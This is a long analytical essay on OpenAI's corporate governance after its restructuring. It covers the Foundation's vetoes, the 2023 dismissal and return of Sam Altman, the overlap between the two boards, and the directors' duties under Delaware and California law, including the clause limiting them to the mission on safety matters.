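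A company can give up benefit corporation status quietly, as Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, did. It started in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, so Delaware's thresholds did not apply to it. CNBC reported in August 2025, citing Nevada records, that xAI had given up the status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own mission. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its for-profit arm would become a PBC, it cited "X.ai" as another AGI lab with that structure, apparently unaware that xAI had dropped the status about a year earlier.

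The change was on the public record, but somebody had to look for it. A drafter who relies on public benefit status should therefore require the company to give people who would object early notice of any vote on dropping that status.

### What the OpenAI Foundation can veto

The OpenAI Foundation does not have to rely on its percentage of the shares. It also holds the Class N stock, through which it appoints OpenAI Group's directors. Under paragraph 7 of the memorandum with California, OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval to do any of the following while the Foundation holds that stock:

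1. Amend its Corporate Governance Guidelines.
2. Amend any provision of Article III of its certificate, the article on its public benefit.
3. Agree to or complete a sale of material assets or a "Deemed Liquidation Event", a term that usually covers a sale of the whole company.
4. Issue more Class N stock.
5. Create or issue other stock that can vote in elections of directors, with an exception for some Class B stock.
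6. Change its certificate or bylaws, including through a merger, in a way that disproportionately harms the Foundation as holder of the Class N stock.

The second veto directly protects the mission, and it also protects the safety clause. It applies to "any provision" of Article III of OpenAI Group's certificate. The memorandum describes that article simply as the one that states the mission, but Not for Private Gain cites the article's second paragraph for the safety clause. If the drafters had put the clause in an article on directors' duties, the Foundation might have had no clear veto over its removal.

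The same veto should prevent the company from quietly dropping its public benefit status, as xAI did. A Delaware PBC has to state its public benefit in its certificate, and OpenAI Group does so in Article III, so dropping the status would require an amendment that the Foundation must approve.

A merger might also avoid the veto over changes to the mission. When one company merges into another, the surviving company can have a different certificate, and Delaware courts do not automatically treat this as an amendment. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), holders of preferred shares won a separate vote on a merger because their certificate expressly gave them a vote on changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". The memorandum's sixth veto mentions mergers, but its second, which covers the mission, does not. The third would cover a sale to an outsider, but perhaps not a reorganisation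 in which the same shareholders kept control. The memorandum leaves the details to other documents, which may close this gap. Any drafter copying the arrangement should add the merger wording to the second veto.

The other four vetoes mostly protect the Foundation's position. If OpenAI Group could issue new Class N stock to an investor, for example, the Foundation would have to share its power over directors. The sixth veto partly repeats the Delaware Code, which already gives a class of shares a separate vote on an amendment that harms its special rights, but the veto also covers bylaws and mergers.

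These rules protect the mission well against shareholders. Even if every investor in OpenAI Group wanted to delete it, the company's board would first have to propose the change, and even a 74% vote would fail if the Foundation refused. Not for Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI Group had not amended its certificate since the restructuring.

The vetoes are much less useful against the directors. If the nine people who sit on both boards decided that the mission was a mistake, they could propose the amendment as directors of OpenAI Group and approve it as directors of the Foundation. They could outvote Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board. The approval may need fewer votes than a change to the Foundation's own certificate. If the 2016 voting rules still apply and approval is an ordinary board decision, four votes at a meeting of six directors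 would be enough. The voting requirement would not stop the nine, though a court or an attorney general might enforce the different duties they would owe as Foundation directors.

The Foundation's board can also give up all the vetoes at once by relinquishing the Class N stock. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, the decision whether to do so, "if ever, is in the control of the NFP Board" (the nonprofit's board). Paragraph 7 applies only while the Foundation holds the stock. A board embarrassed to approve deleting the mission could instead surrender the stock, perhaps in exchange for more ordinary shares, and leave the deletion to others. Surrendering the stock is not named in the memorandum's list of events requiring advance notice, but a change of control of OpenAI Group is, and giving up the power to appoint every director would very likely count as one.

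Such a request would most likely come with a stock market listing. In *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, Wehner (2026) reported in June 2026 that OpenAI had confidentially submitted the paperwork for a listing but had not made a final decision on timing. Companies often rewrite their certificates when they list, and new investors may prefer shares that can vote for directors. The Foundation could refuse, but its stake would be worth much more if the listing went well, and bankers would tell its directors that its special rights were lowering the price. Not for Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers will survive a listing, and to publish the Foundation's written approval if the listing involves anything on the veto list.

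### How hard should it be to change a mission?

People who write a mission can be wrong, as OpenAI's founders arguably were about open-sourcing. In the 2018 OpenAI Charter, the company said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. If the founders had locked a firmer version of the open-source promise, later directors who believed a powerful model was dangerous to publish would have had to either publish it or break the law. A strict lock would also have prevented the 2020 amendment, which made AGI the subject of the mission.

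Supermajority rules also give power to a minority that holds out. If a change to the mission needs nine of eleven votes, three directors can block it, whether to protect humanity, to protect an investor who benefits from the old wording, or to stop the board from making the mission stricter. Later directors usually know more than the founders did about the technology and how the company behaves, so it is odd to trust them to run the company but not to correct a sentence written before it had a product.

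A founder who expects to be tempted later has good reason to make the charter hard to amend now. A board is most likely to want an amendment when its judgement is least reliable. When OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of the business, it was already under pressure to restructure from the terms of its recent funding. Directors in that position can easily mistake what their investors need for a new insight about the mission. People also give money, work for less or accept regulation more readily because they believe a promise will last. If the board can cancel it with six votes, the promise is weaker than they thought.

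The arguments for flexibility apply mainly to means, and the arguments for entrenchment mainly to ends. A careful board might have to reconsider open-sourcing, a particular corporate structure or a method of testing models in a few years. It is harder to imagine a discovery showing that AGI should benefit only some people, or that shareholders' profits should count in deciding whether a model is safe. A drafter can therefore put the purpose and the order of priorities in a short article that is very hard to amend, and put the methods somewhere easier to change. OpenAI Group's Article III comes close to this design.

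For the protected part of the text, requiring a moderate majority of directors, a delay, and the consent of someone outside the board is probably more useful than requiring a very high majority alone. The delay lets a funding deadline pass. The outsider should not need the money the directors are trying to raise, but does not have to be wiser than they are. An outsider can be stubborn or badly informed, but that is a smaller problem than a voting threshold that six directors can meet by removing the other five.

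## Who chooses the directors, and who can replace them

A mission has no effect until directors decide what it requires. They hire the chief executive, approve the budget and judge whether a product launch benefits humanity. So whoever can appoint and remove directors can change how a company applies its mission without amending the text. Appointments also attract less attention than amendments. A company has to file an amendment with the state, but it can appoint a director for his knowledge of banking without having to ask how he interprets the mission.

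OpenAI's nonprofit board fills its own seats. In November 2023 it also controlled the whole business, and investors had no votes. Its formal position was very strong, but it lost that position within five days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had six directors at the time. Three worked at OpenAI, Altman as chief executive, Greg Brockman as president and Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist. D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley came from outside. Three more directors, Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, had left earlier in 2023, according to an article that the Lifeboat Foundation republished. Nobody had replaced them, so a majority took four votes instead of the five needed on a board of nine.

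In October 2025, in a sworn deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that he had spent at least a year considering whether to propose Altman's removal. He had been waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The board's membership changed during that year, under the same mission. Sutskever also wrote a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other.

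On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman from the board, which he chaired. Brockman said he had not known about the meeting, and Fortune (2023) reported that he quit the company as soon as he heard.

OpenAI's 2016 bylaws would have allowed all of this. They let the board remove any officer "with or without cause", so the four would not have needed to prove misconduct. A special board meeting required at least 48 hours' notice to every director. But the directors were also the corporation's members, and members could act without a meeting or notice if enough of them signed a written consent. If these rules still applied in 2023, four signatures were enough to remove Altman and Brockman from the board. The remaining four could then have dismissed Altman as chief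 executive if they all signed a second consent.

### How people without votes replaced the board

The board first made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. She pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft, and it offered jobs to any OpenAI employees who wanted to follow them.

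More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 750 employees signed a letter saying they would quit unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men, according to Fortune. Hood, Hudson and Atkinson (2023), in *OpenAI's Unique Setup Led to Governance Debacle, Worker Revolt*, put the share of the workforce in revolt at almost 95%. Sutskever changed his mind and supported Altman's return.

None of these people had a vote, but their threat was credible. California does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Microsoft had the money and computers to employ them, and it already had rights to OpenAI's technology, except for any AGI. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign, because a planned sale of their shares, which valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, was now in doubt. The directors could have kept their seats for as long as they liked, but the company would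 soon have had hardly any staff.

Since nobody could remove the directors, the revolt could succeed only if they agreed to elect their own replacements. Late on 21 November, they agreed in principle that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board of three: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only one of the four to keep his seat. Altman formally returned on 29 November, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board.

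Neither Altman's dismissal nor its reversal required overriding any clause in OpenAI's documents. The old directors properly used their power over appointments to hand control to other people. More formal power would not have kept them in control, because they already had all they needed. They lacked a successor whom the staff would follow and an explanation for the dismissal that they were willing to publish. A board that expects to dismiss a popular chief executive for the sake of a mission should prepare both beforehand.

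Investors also had no votes in late 2024, when their funding terms pushed OpenAI to restructure. The Fletcher School described the required structure as a more traditional business in which investors could own shares without profit caps and possibly take board seats. Outsiders can put this kind of pressure on any board whose company depends on them, whatever the company's certificate says about who appoints directors.

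### Two accounts of what went wrong

Toner gave the removed directors' side in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and misrepresented what was happening at the company, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Part-time directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know about the company. If they cannot rely on the chief executive, they cannot tell whether the company is following its mission. On this account, Altman's lack of candour was reason enough to dismiss him, even without a specific safety failure.

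Altman's supporters thought the board was not competent to run the company. In the article republished by the Lifeboat Foundation, one venture capitalist said that after Hoffman's departure the remaining directors were not the leaders "you would want governing the most important private company in the world". The employees complained in their letter that the board had never supported its accusations with evidence and had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

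That remark was a defensible reading of the text, though the employees presented it as proof of the board's recklessness. OpenAI's mission is about how AGI turns out for humanity, and a charity with that purpose might in some circumstances have to let its own business fail. Employees were never likely to accept this reading, and most outside investors would not have either. It was the official reading for a few days, until other directors took over.

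The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. OpenAI announced the result in March 2024 and said the firm had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In the summary the board published, Gerut (2024) reported, WilmerHale concluded that the old board had not realised the dismissal would "destabilize" the company and had not let Altman respond to its concerns. It also found that the old board had "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal".

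The new board treated that last finding as a vindication of Altman, expressing full confidence in him and returning him to the board. But the old directors did not need a reason that compelled them to remove him. The rules allowed removal without cause, so they only had to decide that someone else should run the company, and the firm agreed that they were free to do so. The review did more damage to their reputation for judgement, since directors who fail to foresee the obvious reaction to their decision are poor guardians of a mission. The people who commissioned the review, however, owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back.

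The dispute came up at trial in 2026, in Musk's suit against OpenAI. His lawyers presented hours of testimony about Altman's removal and return, which his lead lawyer said called into question Altman's integrity and commitment to the mission. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reported that the jury decided the case on timing alone, so it did not rule on which account of 2023 is right.

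### A reconstituted board

In March 2024 the three directors elected four more: Altman; Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. The blogger thezvi counted Altman as a solid vote for himself and asked who the other three were. All three had run or advised large organisations, experience that critics had said the old board lacked.

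The board has kept changing since then. Longterm Wiki's *OpenAI Foundation*, which checked OpenAI's own list in March 2026, named eight directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Altman, Zico Kolter, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi. In July the board added David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) linked their appointment to a possible stock market listing in 2027. Paul Christiano joined in September.

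| Date | Directors of the nonprofit | Of these, on the board before the 2023 dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2023 | 6 | 6 |
| Late November 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| March 2024 | 7 | 2 |
| March 2026 | 8 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 11 | 2 |

Of the current directors, only Altman and D'Angelo, who voted to dismiss him, were on the board at the time of the dismissal. The other nine had no part in the decision, but they all know that every director who voted for it, except D'Angelo, lost their seat.

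Commentators doubt that this board would try again. When OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) said that a future board could in theory still dismiss the company's leadership, but was unlikely to. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, saw "little chance of another dramatic termination" and thought the new members were pressing the company harder for investor returns. These are opinions, and a board can be independent without dismissing anyone. But chief executives take a board's other requests seriously because it can dismiss them, and that power becomes less useful once everyone assumes the board will not use it.

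### Who appoints and removes OpenAI Group's directors

The restructuring gave the Foundation's directors a second board to appoint, OpenAI Group's. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum with California, the Foundation's board has "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors while it holds the Class N stock. It also has "the power and authority" to remove them, but without the word "sole", that wording doesn't make the removal power exclusive.

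Not for Private Gain cites OpenAI Group's certificate as the explanation. Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The board had nine directors in autumn 2026, so the limit was three. Only the Foundation can fill the empty seats, so investors can remove a director but cannot choose the replacement.

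This power would be difficult to use against the Foundation's wishes. At one vote per share, a two-thirds vote would require about 90% of the other shareholders' combined shares while the Foundation keeps its 26%, and about 78% if new share issues reduced its holding to 15%. The Foundation can act much faster because it needs only a vote of its own board. Still, Not for Private Gain raised the concern that investors could target directors who put the mission ahead of returns. The threat of removal might make a director more cautious well before anyone had collected the votes.

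Keeping appointments away from investors protects incumbent directors as well as the mission. In February 2025, Nolan reported in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that OpenAI's executives were considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to resist an unsolicited takeover bid from Musk. The same rights would help any incumbents stay in office, whether or not they cared about AGI benefiting humanity. *Not for Private Gain* pointed out that if most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, the power to appoint would mainly strengthen them against large shareholders such as Microsoft.

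The agreement with California also requires a majority of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Independent directors cannot be employees or managers, or have a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. OpenAI Group's own board decides who meets that last condition. The *OpenAI Report Card* gives two examples of ties that outsiders might want to check. D'Angelo holds equity in Cerebras, a chip company that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI, and Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is also an OpenAI business partner. These ties don't show that either man has put his own interests first, but both sit on the board that assesses such ties.

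OpenAI Group must also have a nominating and governance committee made up only of independent directors. In most companies, such a committee finds and recommends candidates. If it does the same at OpenAI Group, the company's own directors will propose candidates and the Foundation will approve them. The Foundation's exclusive power to appoint directors would then be close to a power to reject them. To use it, the Foundation's directors would have to turn down candidates whom most of them, as directors of the company, had already accepted.

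### Dismissing the chief executive now

In 2023 four of the nonprofit's six directors were enough to dismiss Altman. OpenAI adopted a stricter rule during the restructuring, according to an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk at the 2026 trial, summarised in Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026). Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require the votes of two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors to dismiss the chief executive.

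Schizer reportedly said that Altman needed only two directors besides himself to keep his job. That does not fit the rule as Shopifreaks described it. OpenAI Group had seven voting directors in spring 2026. If Altman was the only employee among them, six could vote on his dismissal and four votes would remove him, so he would need three supporters. Two would be enough under a different rule, in which all seven vote and Altman votes for himself. The difference matters because a chief executive should not vote on his own dismissal.

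After the July appointments, OpenAI Group had nine voting directors, eight of whom were presumably not employees. Under the rule as reported, six of those eight would have to vote for dismissal, so any three could block it. An ordinary majority of the eight would be five.

There is a case for the higher threshold. Hasty dismissals do damage, as the 2023 board showed, and two-thirds is not an unreasonable requirement for such a large decision. Shopifreaks contrasted the rule with a finding that only about a third of large listed companies still use supermajority votes, but those provisions usually cover shareholder votes, so they are little guide to how many directors it should take to dismiss a chief executive. The stronger objection is that the rule could make the mission harder to enforce. A board that loses trust in a chief executive over safety will probably be divided, and a majority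 short of two-thirds could not dismiss them.

The Foundation may be able to get around the two-thirds rule by changing who votes. Suppose four of the eight non-employee directors want Altman to go, two short of the six they need. If Kolter and Christiano agree with them, they have six of the Foundation's eleven votes. Assuming a simple majority can use the Foundation's removal power, those six could remove two of Altman's supporters from OpenAI Group's board. The original four would then be exactly two-thirds of the six remaining non-employee directors.

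This manoeuvre would be lawful on those assumptions, but it would closely resemble the events of November 2023, and employees could again threaten to leave. It also shows why the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board matter more than two directors normally would. Without Christiano, the same group would have five of ten votes and could not act.

### Nine people on both boards

Nine people sat on the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group in autumn 2026: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Vélez and Vince. When the Foundation considers whether to remove a Group director, nine of the eleven people voting are Group directors themselves.

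Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence of it ever imposing its values on the for-profit. This overstates the case, since the nonprofit once dismissed the chief executive. But the board that did so did not have to act against its own decisions as the company's board. Today's directors serve in both roles, so before intervening as Foundation directors, they would have to conclude that they had done badly as company directors.

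Overlap is useful because directors who sit on both boards know what the company is doing, while a separate nonprofit board might learn of problems late or only from management. To help manage the conflict between the two roles, OpenAI's agreement with California requires directors who serve on both boards to take annual training from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers. The training can remind directors which role they are acting in, but it does not give the Foundation a view independent of the company's board.

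Both states therefore asked for at least one director besides the chair of the Safety and Security Committee to serve only the nonprofit, but they worded the requirement differently. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, the Foundation's board had to have, within a year of the restructuring, "at least two directors", including the committee's chair, who would not serve on OpenAI Group's board. Under California's memorandum, within the same period, at least one "current" director of the nonprofit besides the chair "will serve only" on the nonprofit's board.

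Christiano joined on 9 September 2026, about seven weeks before the year ended. He had led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on keeping advanced AI consistent with human interests. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, he became a director of the Foundation, a member of its Safety and Security Committee and a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported instead that he was joining both boards, in which case he would have met neither state's requirement.

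Christiano clearly meets Delaware's condition, because an observer can attend meetings and read the papers but is not a director. He probably also meets California's requirement that he serve "only" on the Foundation's board, even if he attends the company's meetings. The memorandum gives Kolter full rights to observe OpenAI Group's meetings in the same paragraph that bars him from being one of its directors, so the parties evidently saw observing those meetings as compatible with serving only on the Foundation's board.

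The word "current" is harder to interpret, because Christiano was not a director when the parties signed the memorandum in October 2025. If "current" refers to that date, OpenAI promised that someone already on the Foundation's board would give up a seat on OpenAI Group's board, and appointing a newcomer did not fulfil the promise. If it means in office when the year ends, Christiano qualifies.

The boards would have been different under the two readings. Seven of the eight directors on the March 2026 list (88%) sat on both boards. If one of those seven had left OpenAI Group's board, the overlap would have fallen to six of eight (75%). OpenAI instead added two directors to both boards in July and one to the Foundation's board alone in September, which brought the overlap to nine of eleven (82%).

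Christiano probably satisfies California's requirement too. The looser reading matches Delaware's condition, and the two states negotiated together. OpenAI's critics also accept the appointment. Not for Private Gain had urged OpenAI in November 2025 to meet the requirement with a new, independent director who had relevant expertise, and the *OpenAI Report Card* concedes that the appointment met it, though "just barely". A court would hear the stricter reading only if California's attorney general raised it, and he would have little reason to dispute one word when the state got a more qualified safety specialist than it had asked for.

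Christiano is also unlikely to stay silent on the board. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* reports that he has said the industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His government work could have created a conflict of interest, because he advises the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models from companies such as OpenAI. The Foundation said he would recuse himself at the Center from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

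But he depends on his colleagues for his seat. Under the 2016 bylaws, the Foundation's directors stand for election every year, and their fellow directors can remove them without giving a reason. A majority also decides who sits on the board's committees. If those rules still apply, the nine directors who serve on both boards could replace Kolter and Christiano with two people who agreed with them. The agreements with the states would require the replacements to stay off OpenAI Group's board, but would not require them to be independent-minded or to know anything about AI safety.

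A fixed term, with removal only for serious misconduct, would make such a seat much safer. It would also protect a bad appointment, so the drafter has to consider who makes the first appointment. Another approach is to let people outside the board choose the director, as Anthropic does with its trustees. Without either protection, the directors who are supposed to check the majority will still need its votes to stay in office.

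## What the mission requires of directors, and how much discretion it leaves

Directors whose seats are secure still have to work out what the mission requires when they vote on a product launch or a funding round. At OpenAI, that depends on which board is voting and on what. The OpenAI Foundation's directors must serve its charitable purpose. OpenAI Group's directors normally balance the mission against other interests, but on safety and security they may consider only the mission. The nine people who sit on both boards must apply all three standards.

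### Why courts rarely overrule a board

A duty can demand a great deal of directors and still be hard to enforce. Delaware law distinguishes between how directors ought to behave and the test a judge applies when someone sues them. The state's Court of Chancery explained the difference in *In re Trados* (2013), excerpted in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*. Directors ought to act in good faith and decide carefully, but a judge may let a decision stand even if they fell short of that standard.

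Judges review most board decisions under the business judgment rule, presuming that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the corporation. A judge will consider whether the decision was wise only if a challenger disproves part of this, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally or never read the board papers. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* treats this deference as the hallmark of the state's corporate law. The deference is sensible because judges usually see a decision only after it has gone wrong, and directors who could lose a lawsuit over every failure would avoid worthwhile risks.

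Directors of an ordinary company can choose how to make money, and their results can be measured by profit. OpenAI's purpose, to benefit all of humanity, has no comparable measure. Its board could publish a powerful model so that everyone can use it, or withhold it so that nobody can misuse it. It could charge high prices to fund safety research, or give the product away. Directors could honestly defend any of these choices as serving the purpose, and a judge applying the business judgment rule would have no reason to prefer one.

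### What a charity's directors owe its purpose

Charity directors get similar deference, within limits set out in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a family's fight for control of a charitable foundation. A store owner had set up the foundation in 1931. Its members elected its directors, and its certificate required at least three members at all times. From 1973 the founder's grandson, Fred Kirby, was the only member. After eleven years he secretly made his wife and four children members. When his three siblings, who were directors, found out, they changed the bylaws to make the directors the members instead. Fred's family then voted the siblings off the board, and the siblings sued, joined by Delaware's attorney general.

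Fred won on almost every issue. The court threw out the siblings' bylaw because it contradicted the certificate. It agreed that Fred had broken the certificate by leaving the foundation with one member for so long, but he had since filled the places, so there was nothing left to order. His treatment of his siblings, however unkind, was within his powers because it had not harmed the foundation, whose assets had grown from $15 million to $195 million under his management.

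The judges would not review the wisdom of such decisions unless one posed a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charity's goals or put its assets at risk.

Directors face a stricter test when they have a conflict of interest. The attorney general had challenged a 1985 share swap between the foundation and Alleghany, a company that Fred chaired. All four foundation directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, and two of them sat on its board. Those two had stayed out of Alleghany's vote, but the court found this irrelevant because they had voted for the deal as foundation directors. The foundation had no independent director to approve the swap, so the four had to show that the price and the negotiations were entirely fair to the foundation. They succeeded, largely because the two sides had exchanged shares at market prices.

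This part of the ruling matters for OpenAI because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If the Foundation were to consider trading its Class N stock for more ordinary shares in the company, the nine should, under the reasoning in *Oberly*, leave the decision to Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, or expect to have to prove in court that the deal was fair to the charity. The argument is weaker against a director who holds no shares in OpenAI Group, because every director in *Oberly* had money at stake.

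*Oberly* gives less guidance on what a particular mission requires. The Kirby foundation's purposes covered religious, charitable, scientific, literary and educational work, and nobody accused Fred of funding the wrong things.

California's Court of Appeal ruled on a real change of direction in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). A nonprofit corporation had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a minimum rent of $800,000 a year that later rose to $1 million. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in East and South Central Los Angeles. The state's attorney general objected, and the court agreed with him.

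The corporation's articles, the Californian equivalent of a certificate, listed several purposes, but the court concluded that all of them depended on a working hospital. It also relied on the corporation's name, its 44 years of running a hospital, its fundraising and what it had told the tax authorities. The corporation could run clinics alongside the hospital but not in place of it. The judges were willing to assume that the clinics were a good use of the money, but the question was whether the articles authorised the new work.

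The same board had agreed to pay pensions to elderly nuns of the religious order that founded the hospital. The order had claimed $16 million for past work, although the hospital had paid whatever the order asked for at the time. Even nuns who had never worked at the hospital would have received pensions. The court refused to allow the pensions because the board had no reasonable basis for accepting the claim.

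*Queen of Angels* would have been a difficult precedent for OpenAI's abandoned plan, under which the nonprofit would have stopped controlling the business and turned to charitable work in fields such as health care. That work may be as worthy as free clinics, but its worth would not have settled whether the nonprofit's purpose allowed the change. The comparison is limited, though, because the hospital's articles named an activity, and a judge could see that it had stopped. OpenAI's directors could have argued that spending billions on health and education was another way to achieve the outcome named in its certificate, which is that AGI benefits everyone. The California judges also treated the charity's assets as held in trust for its stated purpose, while the Delaware court in *Oberly* applied the more flexible rules of corporate law because the founder had chosen a corporation over a trust.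 A case about OpenAI, a Delaware corporation with assets in California, could depend on which approach the judge took.

### Balancing in a public benefit corporation

OpenAI Group's directors have more freedom on ordinary business. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) lists the three interests that directors of a Delaware PBC must balance: the public benefit in its certificate, the people its conduct materially affects, and its shareholders' financial interests. Section 365 of the Delaware Code, which imposes this duty, does not rank the interests or set their weights. Directors satisfy the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgment would have approved it. A board could therefore comply whether it gave the mission a great deal of weight or very little.

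The same freedom protects a board that wants to put the mission first. If directors turn down a profitable contract because they think it would hurt the public, shareholders will find it hard to win a lawsuit over the lost money. This protection is probably the most valuable thing about the PBC form for a board that believes in its mission, but it does little to keep a company on mission once the board has stopped believing in it.

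The Foundation's power to appoint the directors doesn't help much either. Not for Private Gain pointed out in May 2025 that directors chosen by a nonprofit have the same duty to balance as directors chosen by investors, and might conclude that it required them to put profit first. The nonprofit could replace them, but their successors would face the same facts and the same duty. This argument overstates the problem a little, because a duty this loose will rarely force anyone to choose profit. A successor who cared more about the mission could usually decide the other way without breaking the law. But the group was right that the power to appoint is not a substitute for a stronger duty. It also noted that no reported case had enforced a company's public benefit in more than a decade of Delaware PBCs.

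The 2023 LLC agreement put the mission ahead of profit in every kind of decision. OpenAI Group's certificate keeps that priority only for safety and security. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain regretted that the priority did not explicitly cover other areas where commercial interests might conflict with the mission, such as lobbying.

Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, annual training for people on both boards should teach them to serve the mission rather than "private or other interests". This wording seems to assume a broader duty. It is accurate for the Foundation's board, but for OpenAI Group's board it is accurate only on safety and security, because on everything else the statute requires directors to consider shareholders. The wording describes a training course and probably does not create a duty, but a trainer who follows it literally will teach OpenAI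 Group's directors a stricter rule than the one that applies to them.

### The mission-only clause

According to the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI Group's directors must "consider only the Mission" on safety and security, and may not consider shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". This requirement removes two of the three interests that PBC directors normally balance.

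Its legal basis is section 141(a), which allows a certificate to limit the board's authority, as the *Quickturn* case showed. A shareholder who lost money when OpenAI held back a model might still object that a certificate cannot remove a balancing duty that the legislature imposed on every PBC. OpenAI could reply that section 141(a) allows this kind of limit, and that investors knew about it when they bought their shares. OpenAI has the stronger argument, but no court appears to have tested it.

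The clause also makes a breach easier to prove, because a challenger can look for evidence that directors discussed the share price before approving a risky release. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly violate the company's certificate.

| Whose decision | What directors must consider | What might persuade a court to step in |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation's board | The charitable purpose | A clear threat to the purpose or assets, or an unfair deal approved by conflicted directors |
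| OpenAI Group's board, ordinary business | The mission, people materially affected and shareholders | An uninformed, conflicted or irrational decision |
| OpenAI Group's board, safety and security | The mission alone | Any of the faults that matter in ordinary business, or proof that directors considered a forbidden interest |

The clause's scope depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum applies the clause to issues "related to the OpenAI enterprise", and the summary in Delaware News adds "and its technology", but neither defines the term. Under the memorandum, the clause does cover all decisions that members of the Safety and Security Committee make in that role. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models, so the clause covers the decision whether to release a dangerous model.

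Many other decisions are less clear. OpenAI Group's board might approve a budget that shifts computing power from safety research to products, sign a military contract, lobby against a safety law, or adopt a training method that makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor. All of these affect safety, but a board could describe them as ordinary business. Not for Private Gain reported that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not said publicly how it interprets the phrase. The contract that gives the committee its approval rights uses similar language and is not public either, so outsiders cannot tell what the committee may veto.

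The committee may be able to widen the clause's scope by raising issues itself. If it takes up a military contract as a safety question, its members must consider only the mission, and OpenAI Group's directors would find it hard to insist that the contract had nothing to do with safety. If the committee waits for management to raise problems, management will in practice decide what counts as a safety question.

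As the memorandum describes it, the clause also applies only to directors. Employees decide how to test a model, how closely to watch it and when to resume after something goes wrong, as they did before the Hugging Face attack. Not for Private Gain asked in May 2025 for a duty that covered the company's officers as well. Without one, the clause may not cover safety decisions that never reach the board.

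A drafter can avoid much of this uncertainty by listing the decisions that always count as safety matters, such as releases, large training runs and cuts to safety staff. The certificate should also name someone other than the board to classify doubtful cases, because the classification determines how much discretion the board has.

### Three decisions

Suppose OpenAI has built a model that is unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The Safety and Security Committee objects to its release, but OpenAI Group's board wants to release it because a competitor is about to launch something similar. This is plainly a safety issue, because the committee can halt a release even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. If the directors' emails show that they were worried about losing customers, they have broken the certificate. Releasing the model would also breach the contract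 that gives the committee its approval right.

Well-advised directors would give a different reason, perhaps that the model will help companies fix weaknesses before criminals find them, or that the competitor's version is more dangerous. The clause allows both reasons because they concern the mission, and a court could only ask whether the directors believed them.

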